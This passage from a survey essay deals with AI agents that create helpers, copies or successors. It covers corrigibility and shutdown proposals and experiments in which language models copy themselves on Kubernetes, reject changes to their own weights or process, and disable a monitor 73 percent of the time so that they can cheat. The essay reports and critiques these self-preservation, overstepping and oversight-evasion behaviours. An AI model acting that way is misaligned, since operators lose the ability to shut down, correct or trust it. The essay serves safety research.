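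2. If Peano arithmetic proves φ, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this much from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves φ.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof, and they cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, makes cooperation possible here. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

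FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it also finds a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

In 2014, LaVictoire and colleagues studied a wider class of such programs, called "modal agents". These are idealised, because they can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots that search only proofs up to a fixed length also cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough.

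These results give an agent a reason to delegate even to a program no more capable than itself. An agent that uses causal decision theory has this reason too, because publishing the program causes the other side to respond to it. But the other side must be able to prove something about what the program will do, and nobody can currently do that for large neural networks in general. A credible delegate might therefore have to be much simpler than its maker.

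### Giving a delegate a different goal

In other cases, it helps to change the delegate's goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or give way, and can do either with or without an army. Having an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both representatives raise one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war.

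The countries could agree to make their representatives leave the army at home. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. From the representatives' point of view, the new game has exactly the same structure as the old one, so they should play it in the same way. But the countries' real payoffs are different:

| Representatives' choices | With armies | Without armies, under the new instructions |
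|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands and the other gives way | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both give way | 1 each | 1 each |

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves neither country worse off, however the representatives would have played. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert, or even estimate the risk of war. If each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

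This works only if the representatives wrongly believe that a harmless clash is harmful. If they knew how little their countries would really lose, they would have less reason to give way. This is another exception to the theorems on goal preservation, because the other side responds to the representative's goal itself. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, or its unarmed representative could face an army.

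Sometimes one side can do this alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. The first is tempted to steal it, so the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's utilities so that it still chooses between projects as it would if theft were allowed. The second robot can then stop guarding the resource, and both owners benefit.

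A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something harmless, such as keeping a worthless file, than about the agent's real goal. A blackmailer then gains more by threatening the file. The successor makes the same concessions the agent would have made, but if the blackmailer carries out the threat, only the file is lost. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

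Safe Pareto improvements don't always require altering anyone's goal. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players make symbolic moves and commit in advance to what each combination will mean. In the paper's version of Chicken, two players who both refuse to swerve get −9 each. With the right commitments and payments, the symbolic game has the same structure, but each player gets −2 in a crash. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made these improvements considerably more common.

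It is plausible that people or programs play equivalent games in the same way, but this doesn't guarantee that agents will agree to such schemes. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a kind of moral hazard in which an agent has a reason to start with higher demands if conflict will be harmless. Its opponent may therefore refuse to take part unless it can check what the agent would have demanded without the scheme. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate a bad outcome if both sides are willing. According to the agenda, the paper gives conditions under which each agent would want to use such a program, but some of these conditions concern what agents believe about opponents who opt out, and may not hold.

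Delegation can also make conflict worse. Suppose two AIs each build a successor that will always demand 60 percent of some resource. If each finishes before it can check what the other has built, the two successors can never reach an agreement. The ability to bind a successor is as useful for making threats and stubborn demands as it is for keeping promises.

### AIXI and the agent outside its world

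All these examples assume that an agent can think of itself as something that others can copy, predict or replace. AIXI, the best-known formal ideal of a general agent, can't easily do this. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that would do well in any computable environment. AIXI starts with every program that could be producing what it observes and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards programs that conflict with its experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the rest. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard for simpler agents.

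Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. AIXI likewise exchanges actions and observations with its environment and assumes that it will choose all its later actions itself. It therefore cannot represent an event that replaces its program with another.

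*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation can scramble its decisions. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back into the dangerous room, each time planning to behave properly. It predicts its observations but plans its actions without predicting them, so it can't learn that it will act badly.

Copies are a problem for a different reason. None of AIXI's hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could produce, and it isn't itself computable. It could still learn that a certain action starts another machine, and learn a lot about how that machine behaves.

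### Putting the agent back in

An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that it can fail even in a simple environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct observations falls towards zero. They also prove that a corrected version, whose probabilities add up to 1, eventually learns any deterministic environment of the kind they consider, whatever actions it takes. It is still unknown whether something similar holds for environments with chance events.

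The failure is less serious than it looks because the proof uses actions that an adversary picked to cause trouble, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them.

Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let a program predict itself, offer a better fix. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent approach, but they point out that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement.

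Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines the two ideas. It chooses only its next action and predicts the ones after that, so it can learn that radiation will make it misbehave. But it may also distrust its later self. Suppose the agent wants to reach another island and can swim well. It may stay on the shore because it isn't sure it will choose to swim once it is in the water, and staying there prevents it from finding out.

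Wyeth hoped to prove that an agent confident enough that it would keep following its own decision rule would act almost perfectly. He now marks the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated. He says he has not yet studied how such an agent would play against copies of itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that consider hypotheses about the whole "universe", including themselves. They give more weight to hypotheses that take less code to describe, so they favor universes in which two agents share a program over those in which the programs are unrelated. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, which leads it to cooperate with an identical twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This approach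 avoids the undefined counterfactuals of functional decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues describe their approach as a form of evidential decision theory. They argue that this suits an agent that is part of its world, because its choices are events in that world rather than interventions from outside. The argument is reasonable, but such an agent would presumably still pay the researcher in the scandal case.

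If the true universe is among those an agent considers, its predictions provably become accurate, and groups of such agents settle into behaviour that is nearly the best response to each agent's own beliefs. This holds for agents that plan further and further ahead, but agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead may never settle into such behaviour. An agent's beliefs about actions it never tries can also stay wrong. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that making a copy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never make one and so never discover its mistake.

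None of these results shows what an embedded agent would do about a successor. Meulemans and colleagues leave out cases in which the agent or its environment changes the agent's policy, and they list safe self-modification as an open problem. Their guarantee of accurate mutual prediction requires every agent to use the same oracle, so it has little bearing on a successor with a different design. The agents also have far more computing power than any real machine, so they lack one of the most practical reasons to build a successor, which is that it could think faster.

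## Whether limits on an agent bind the agents it makes

People can limit an agent by giving it an off switch, capping the computing time or energy it uses, or confining it to one machine. Each limit applies only to that agent. Stuart Armstrong points out in *The subagent problem is really hard* that such limits achieve little if a helper carries on with the task. He thinks installing an off switch is trivial and people can motivate an agent to let them use it, but helpers are a harder problem.

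An agent that doesn't resist its operator can still leave helpers running after it is shut down. Suppose an agent with a Friday deadline will shut down whenever anyone asks. On Monday it starts a few dozen helpers to finish the work sooner. On Tuesday the operator notices that the computation uses the wrong data and shuts the agent down. Unless someone designed the helpers to stop too, they continue with the wrong data until Friday.

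Changing an agent's goal raises the same difficulty. Even an agent that would accept a new goal has no reason, before the change, to build helpers that would also adopt it.

### A rule against making agents

The simplest response would be to forbid an agent to make subagents, but this requires a definition of a subagent, which Armstrong considers almost impossible to find. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a very slow computer. His best suggestion is that subagents plan and react, so they could be detected by how they change the effects of chance events. A meteor on course for Earth should have an enormous effect, but a capable agent might divert it. Armstrong doubts that a ban based on this would work, because an agent could build helpers that fall just outside whatever definition people had chosen.

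A rule that forbids only exact copies is too weak, because it allows successors and small helpers. But a rule against anything that keeps making choices without its maker covers far too much. Under it, an office assistant could not set up a spam filter, schedule a backup that selects which files to save, or ask a colleague to deal with a problem. The scale in the example of the robot and the hundred doors has no natural cut-off, so it doesn't settle where to draw the line either.

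One commenter on the essay suggested banning only the creation of other superintelligent agents, which seemed easier than banning all subagents. Armstrong asked how this would be done, and whether it would rely on the agent's motives or on physical barriers. The narrower ban would have fewer borderline cases, but it would permit any number of subagents that aren't superintelligent, and together these could do a lot of work.

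### Requiring new agents to accept correction

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself and builds new systems. A corrigible agent may therefore create other agents, but only if they are corrigible too.

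The paper then considers what utility function would produce this behaviour in a simple case. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its normal utility function, U_N, describes its task, and a second function, U_S, rewards it for shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will try to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them.

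Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Armstrong, corrects the balance automatically. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. If someone presses it, the agent shuts down, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press.

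Unfortunately, the correction also cancels any concern about whether the agent's helpers shut down. In the paper's example, an agent is starting a construction project and has to write software to control the heavy machinery. Suppose that software which stops the machines on command takes slightly longer to write. With illustrative numbers, the agent compares its options like this:

| Software | U_N if no press | U_S if press | Correction | Total if press |
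|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Doesn't stop on command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

Software that ignores the button is worth 100 to the agent however likely a press is, and software that obeys it is worth 99. The agent therefore writes software that ignores the button, even though the result is disastrous under U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this however small the saving and however large the loss. It does so because it won't give up anything to make sure the machines stop, not because it is trying to keep them running after a shutdown.

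The formula also gives the agent a reason to build strange devices. Suppose a coin toss will be worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula assigns this plan a value of 10.

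*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a variant called causal indifference, which does give an agent an incentive to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building incorrigible subagents. But it gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed, and a human who doesn't know what the subagents are doing may never ask for a shutdown. Holtman also reports that the corrigible agents in the car factory simulation meet the requirement on subagents and successors.

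It is also unclear how much of its resources an agent should devote to keeping its helpers correctable. The indifferent agent devotes none, while an agent told to ensure correctability above all else might use up valuable resources checking the same helper repeatedly. "Shut down" also needs a definition, because machinery that stops the moment someone presses a button could endanger people nearby.

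Soares and colleagues argue against simply adding a penalty for building agents without off switches, because a penalty leaves the agent's original incentive in place and gives it a reason to search for something the penalty doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element, and they think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". The objection is strong if the agent has a lot to gain from an uncorrectable helper, but much weaker if it has almost nothing to gain.

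### Limiting side effects

Armstrong is more hopeful about limits on an agent's influence, because they are meant to count what it does through helpers as well as what it does directly. One such limit is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2020. It treats an action as safe only if the action leaves the agent's prospects for a broad range of other goals more or less unchanged. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts the penalty to agents that see only part of the world:

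Penalty = (1/k) × (|E_b[u₁] − E_b′[u₁]| + … + |E_b[u_k] − E_b′[u_k]|)

Here u₁ to u_k are auxiliary goals, each scored from 0 to 1. E_b is the expected score given what the agent would believe if it did nothing, and E_b′ is the expected score given what it would believe after the action.

Suppose a cleaning robot's auxiliary goals are a working off switch, access to the store room and use of the printer. Taking a set of keys leaves the off switch score at 1 and the printer score at 0.5, but raises the store room score from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes the robot for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. It is meant to discourage an agent from acquiring power as well as from breaking things.

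How well this penalty works when an agent makes helpers depends on whose ability to achieve the auxiliary goals it measures. If it measures only the agent's own ability, a helper's abilities count only to the extent that they change the agent's. The agent and helper together might then be able to do much more than the penalty reflects. This problem resembles the difference between world-directed and self-directed goals, because a limit on "the agent" has to specify which programs that includes.

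Designers can include facts about the world in the penalty, as Nayebi does with whether the off switch works. The penalty then increases whether the agent or its helper damages the switch. But nobody can list everything that matters. Limits on influence also don't stop an agent from making helpers or require it to remove them, so any gap in the definition of influence would leave those helpers in place. Armstrong therefore thinks such limits may not be robust.

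### Removing the reason to resist

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) turns almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to prevent changes. In the main example, an agent on a grid has to reach a target. Its route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables these requests.

The designers want the agent to go straight to the target and shut down if asked. An agent that can refuse shutdown requests goes straight to the target but refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back and forth over the tile until it triggers a request.

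Hudson's method has three parts:

1. The agent gets the option to refuse any update at no cost, where an update is a change of goal or a shutdown. It no longer has a reason to make a detour, because refusing does the same job for free.
2. The agent gets a new reward for each action, equal to the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates. It receives this amount whether or not it really refuses.
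3. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept updates.

In simplified notation, the new reward for action a is

R(a) = Q(a, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(a, refusing) if it doesn't

where Q is the value of the action under the original goal. The agent receives the whole amount when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by still having the same goal tomorrow.

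Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 8 with the detour, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Detour, accept | 8 | 9 |

The agent's best choice is now to take the direct route and accept the update. It also has no reason to trigger requests, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept an update, not for receiving one.

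Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent does as well as it would have done with the original goal. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The claim about performance also assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to the goal behind it. The scientist and the Bribal Cat, who made offers to agents that changed their goals, would break the second assumption. Hudson expects real violations to favour the corrigible agent, since people are more likely to cooperate with it. Interfering with update requests must also always have some downside for the agent, because the new goal doesn't discourage interference that has none.

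In one of Hudson's experiments, small neural networks learned to cross a grid containing a tile that requested shutdown 90 percent of the time. With the new reward, they shut down in 89 to 92 percent of runs, depending on the layout. With every other training method, they shut down in at most 10 percent of runs.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1 percent. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so they may mostly have been following instructions. No agent in any of these experiments could make another agent.

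### Passing the property on

Hudson extends the method to "secondary agents", meaning every agent descended from the first. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives an agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

In the extension, the designers first let the agent refuse updates to its secondary agents as well as to itself. An agent that can protect its secondary agents' goals simply by refusing updates has less reason to build ones that protect themselves. The designers then subtract a penalty from the value of every action that creates an agent whose goal isn't recursively corrigible. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values any action can have. If values range from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 makes every penalized action worse than every other action. Finally, the designers apply the three-part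 method to the goal that includes the penalty. The agent then accepts updates to its secondary agents too, although its reward still assumes that it refused them.

Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and that the agent loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update. But the proof compares performance against the penalised goal, not the original one, so an agent whose best plan involved an uncorrectable helper would do worse than it did before the penalty was added.

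This partly answers the objection that penalties make an agent look for gaps. By the time the penalty applies, the agent has little reason left to build a helper that can't be corrected. Building one might still save some effort, as with the construction machinery, where the software that ignored the button was quicker to write. Hudson's agent would write the software that stops on command, even if this took 50 units of effort instead of 1.

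But the theorem assumes that people already know which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible. Hudson says a full definition is beyond the paper's scope, and suggests that for now the set of such actions could consist of those that train a neural network with an incorrigible goal. This is a reasonable start, but it would leave out the helpers that coding tools already create without training anything. The extension therefore depends on the definition that Armstrong couldn't find.

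Uncertainty would also weaken the guarantee. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a new helper would be uncorrectable. If it multiplies the penalty by that probability, it expects to lose about 2 units, so it would make the helper whenever it expected to gain more than that. The ban would then no longer be absolute, and raising the penalty would encourage the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

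### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without one, and reliably cause it if it prefers what would happen afterwards. Thornley's later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between lifetimes of the same length. Thornley proves that such preferences, together with other conditions, make an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each lifetime length is.

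For example, suppose a plan is worth 5 if shutdown comes after one day and 10 if it comes after two, and each is equally likely. The agent could make shutdown after two days 90 percent likely, but the effort would reduce these values to 4 and 9. An ordinary agent would make the effort, since it raises the expected value from 7.5 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because the effort makes the plan worth less whether shutdown comes after one day or two.

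But a helper can make a plan better for each length. If a helper would raise the values to 7 and 13, Thornley's agent has good reason to make it, whether or not the helper would accept shutdown. In an online comment, Thornley concedes that the proposal by itself doesn't guarantee anything about subagents, but adds that the easiest agent to make is an exact copy, which would be just as neutral as the original. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would have to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities, which would probably require training.

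This is a good reply for copies but is less reassuring for successors, because a maker that trains a more capable agent is already changing the parameters and could remove neutrality unintentionally. Salib's paper clip AI has the same difficulty in passing on its goal.

Thornley also expects people to notice any subagents, because a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to hide them merely to delay its own shutdown. But the agent could have another reason to hide a useful helper. If people would delete the helper, the plan might be worth less to the agent however long the agent itself runs, and being neutral about its own lifetime doesn't make it neutral about the helper's.

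Some critics doubt that an agent would stay neutral. In *Why Not Subagents?*, where "subagents" means parts of one mind, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences will tend to fill them by modifying itself or making commitments. In effect, it would choose a successor without the gaps that keep it neutral. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against their claim that gaps lead agents to choose strategies that are worse whatever happens. Hudson objects instead that a neutral agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. This could make it less useful, and it might not be fully corrigible either.

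### Safety values that helpers inherit

Nayebi's model includes the creation of agents from the start. The agent has five separate utility functions, which reward it for deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task, in that order of priority. It adds them up with weights far enough apart that the safety terms outweigh anything it could gain from the task. Nayebi proves that no single ordinary reward can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind.

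In Nayebi's model, an agent can "spawn" a new process with code, weights or a prompt that it supplies. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent to shut down on request, leave the off switch alone and spawn only agents that do the same. The theorem meets this requirement because spawn is defined to give the new agent its maker's five utility functions. It therefore shows what follows if spawned agents inherit these functions, but not how to ensure that they do. For trained networks, ensuring this is as hard as passing on any other goal.

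Nayebi allows for imperfect learning by putting an upper limit on the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the agent's learning and planning errors multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.3, this sum is about 15 for three rounds and about 73,000 for ten, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the limit to be useful over a long period. The true risk could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

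The rule that the agent waits for approval may be the more useful protection. If the agent learns and plans perfectly, it proposes every action, including spawning, and lets a person accept or reject it. A commenter on Armstrong's essay had similarly suggested that an agent should always ask before doing something new. People can then judge an unusual case without a definition that covers every case in advance. But they have to understand what they are approving, and an agent that starts dozens of helpers a day could send them far too many requests.

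Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the inherited values. In that case, no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The argument is similar to the one behind Rice's theorem: if an agent misbehaves only when some other program stops, a perfect checker would reveal whether that program stops, which Turing proved no general method can do. Checking a fixed number of steps is possible, and Nayebi shows that it can be reasonably quick. But the check could miss rare violations, because it relies on repeated simulated runs, and it could miss any that happen after the last step.

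### Whether helpers make shutdown much harder

Some of these proposals may be more elaborate than the danger warrants. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that existing arguments don't establish that it is hard to design useful agents that people could shut down before they caused a catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, that can outweigh whatever it would gain by continuing to run. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when its owner asks, because the request changes the dog's preference. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, whereas Hudson claims to avoid any such reduction.

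An agent that responded to requests in this way might well pass them on to its helpers. But Thorstad sets aside the requirement that people keep control as a system changes, and an obedient agent can still leave helpers running. In the Friday example, the agent shut down as soon as anyone asked, but its helpers kept running because nobody had arranged for them to stop. That failure is easier to fix than active resistance. If the helpers aren't hiding and the operator has a record of where each one runs, the operator can switch them off.

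## What language models do when they can copy, delegate or shape a successor

Language models already start helper agents every day, as in the coding tools Willison describes. People wrote the function that starts a helper and told the model what it was for, so an agent that uses it to search forty files is doing what its designers intended. This use isn't evidence that the model has a drive to multiply.

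An agent acting on a motive of its own might start helpers against its instructions, keep them running after the job was finished, or hide them. Researchers have tried to get closer to such cases by giving models the means to copy themselves or shape a successor, without asking for a particular result. These studies examine models' choices rather than their abilities, though *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can in principle replicate and evolve. So far, the design of the task and the way a model describes itself explain more of the results than a goal of its own does.

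### Copying as a way to do the job

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models (counting some twice, with and without reasoning) control of a service on Kubernetes, a system for running many instances of a program across a group of machines. They told each agent that it was the service itself, and that it had to watch its queue and response time and take "appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers then raised the load.

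In a second test, the agent had to keep its service continuously available while an automated process kept removing instances to free up resources. Adding instances to the existing deployment (the group that Kubernetes manages together) would not work for long, because the process would remove those too. The agent could succeed only by creating a separate deployment.

Each model had ten trials of each test. An agent counted as having copied itself if it started at least one new instance. The "overuse rate" is the share of trials in which it made more copies than the task needed. These are the results for ten of the models:

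| Model | Load: copied itself | Load: overuse | Removal: copied itself | Removal: separate deployment | Removal: overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
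| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The high rates of copying are much less alarming than they look, because copying was the natural answer to both tasks, and a competent administrator would have done the same in every trial. Adding instances is the usual fix for an overloaded Kubernetes service and takes one command. The paper describes the goal of the load test as keeping response times low "by autonomously scaling replicas", and an agent needed at least three replicas to complete the task. The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports the same test, adds that the prompt told agents to start by reading a Kubernetes operations manual.

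This fits the conditional form of Omohundro's argument, in which an agent copies itself if more copies would get more of its job done. But the operator assigned the job, and any agent that follows instructions well would behave the same way. For models that run on a company's own servers, the "copy" included only the agent's software and settings. The new instance called the same model over the internet, so no weights moved.

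Some models created more instances than the task called for. Under load, the Claude models made exactly two extra instances per trial, while Qwen2.5-72B made 6.6 on average. Most of this overuse looks like poor troubleshooting. When two Qwen3 models could reason before acting, their overuse rates fell from 70 to 50 percent and from 100 to 80 percent. In one log, the smaller model added a second instance, but performance didn't improve. Its reasoning noted that the measurements might be out of date, and it checked before adding more. Without reasoning, it tended to jump straight to a larger number of instances.

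Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, but that share depends on the threshold used. Under load, 14 of the 21 agents made surplus copies in at least one trial, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials.

### Whether the threat of shutdown matters

The second test was meant to find out whether agents copy themselves to survive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues combine copying and overuse into a risk score from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.05 under load to 0.95 when the process was removing instances. They interpret shifts like this as a sign that survival pressure can bring out aggressive replication. However, the score for Qwen2.5-72B, the model that copied itself most freely under load, fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when its service was in danger, which is hard to explain if a survival drive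 caused Claude Sonnet 4's increase.

The scores are also a rough guide to what the agents did. In a log from the 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly requested nine instances in the shrinking deployment. Yet its overuse rate is zero, so the measure evidently leaves out some of the copies an agent requests. In another log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new deployment with three instances, which was enough. It then checked the old deployment, found it still shrinking, and created a second new one. This seems to be a mistake about whether the job was finished.

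A simple control would help separate the explanations. The same agent could look after someone else's web server while the process removed instances of that server. If the agent made just as many spare copies of the server, self-preservation would not be needed to explain the copying. Neither publication includes such a test.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues did vary the load test with four models. They first added a sentence forbidding the agent to consume or interfere with any cluster resources, and then a second sentence warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. The share of trials in which each model copied itself was:

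| Model | Original instructions | Resources forbidden | Forbidden, with shutdown warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The paper describes a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake" in the o4-mini results. But the rise from 20 to 30 percent is one trial out of ten, and o4-mini's overuse rose only from no trials to two, so both changes could easily be chance. The warning did not change how often the other three models copied themselves. The results of the prohibition are more informative. It stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet completely but had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4, although the paper's text says the whole Claude series complied perfectly. The agents did have conflicting instructions, since it is hard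 to relieve an overloaded service without using any resources.

The behaviour would still be a problem for an operator, whether the agent did it to survive or because its instructions said to keep the service running. In the removal test, the cluster was reclaiming resources needed elsewhere, and several agents undid this by setting up instances where the reclaiming process wouldn't find them.

The evidence is also limited because the three publications report only one set of experiments. All three come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the two editions of the framework report give the same results as the paper. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

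### Teaching a model what "I" means

Hao and Ho's October 2026 study of the five things a language model's "I" could refer to has better controls. For each of five open-weight models (gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma), they trained a separate variant on each of the five ideas, 25 in all.

The training used 1,200 short questions and answers for each idea. A weights variant, for example, learned that it is its weight file, that the same file on another machine is also itself, and that it ends when the file no longer exists anywhere. The training did not teach the variants that they should mind ending, because Hao and Ho excluded every statement of a preference, intention or value and had another AI model check each answer for such statements.

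In the first scenario, a maintainer asks the model to approve a change to its weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences. The change leaves the rest alone and doesn't affect how well the work gets done. Hao and Ho report that every kind of variant became more likely to reject the change that would end its own "self", by between 8 and 52 percentage points. Their results for the individual models don't fully support this. Averaged over the five models, rejection rose by about 18 points for weights, 32 for the running process and 43 for the model family, but it barely changed for goals and fell by about 6 points for preferences.

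The main effect holds for the first three and is fairly specific. The family variants resisted the end of their family more than the untrained models did, but were much more willing to approve every other change. Training a model to think of itself as one thing can evidently make it less resistant to losing the others.

Among responses that reached a decision, the untrained models rejected a new goal 69 percent of the time and new preferences 97 percent of the time. The theory of goal preservation predicts this, but the scenario gives no reason for the change, and a cautious administrator would also reject a pointless change to a working system.

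### Copies that serve no purpose

The next scenarios involve other instances. In the table, a "deployment" is one running installation of the model, and the identical deployment has the same weights, memories, goal and preferences.

| What "I" refers to | Identical deployment is "me" | Accepts replacement by identical / unrelated deployment | Approves copying itself / an unrelated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
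| Untrained models | under 1% | 47% / 58% | 15% / 0% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% / 18% | 53% / 29% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% / 28% | 42% / 19% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% / 52% | 43% / 16% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% / 13% | 45% / 25% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% / 5% | 24% / 13% |

The replacement results closely follow the logic of self-directed goals. A weights variant usually refuses to let a maintainer delete its weights, but usually agrees if the same weights will continue elsewhere. A process variant refuses either way, because its process ends in both cases. To answer this way, the model has to work out whether the thing it calls "I" would still exist, which takes more than matching words in the question to words from training.

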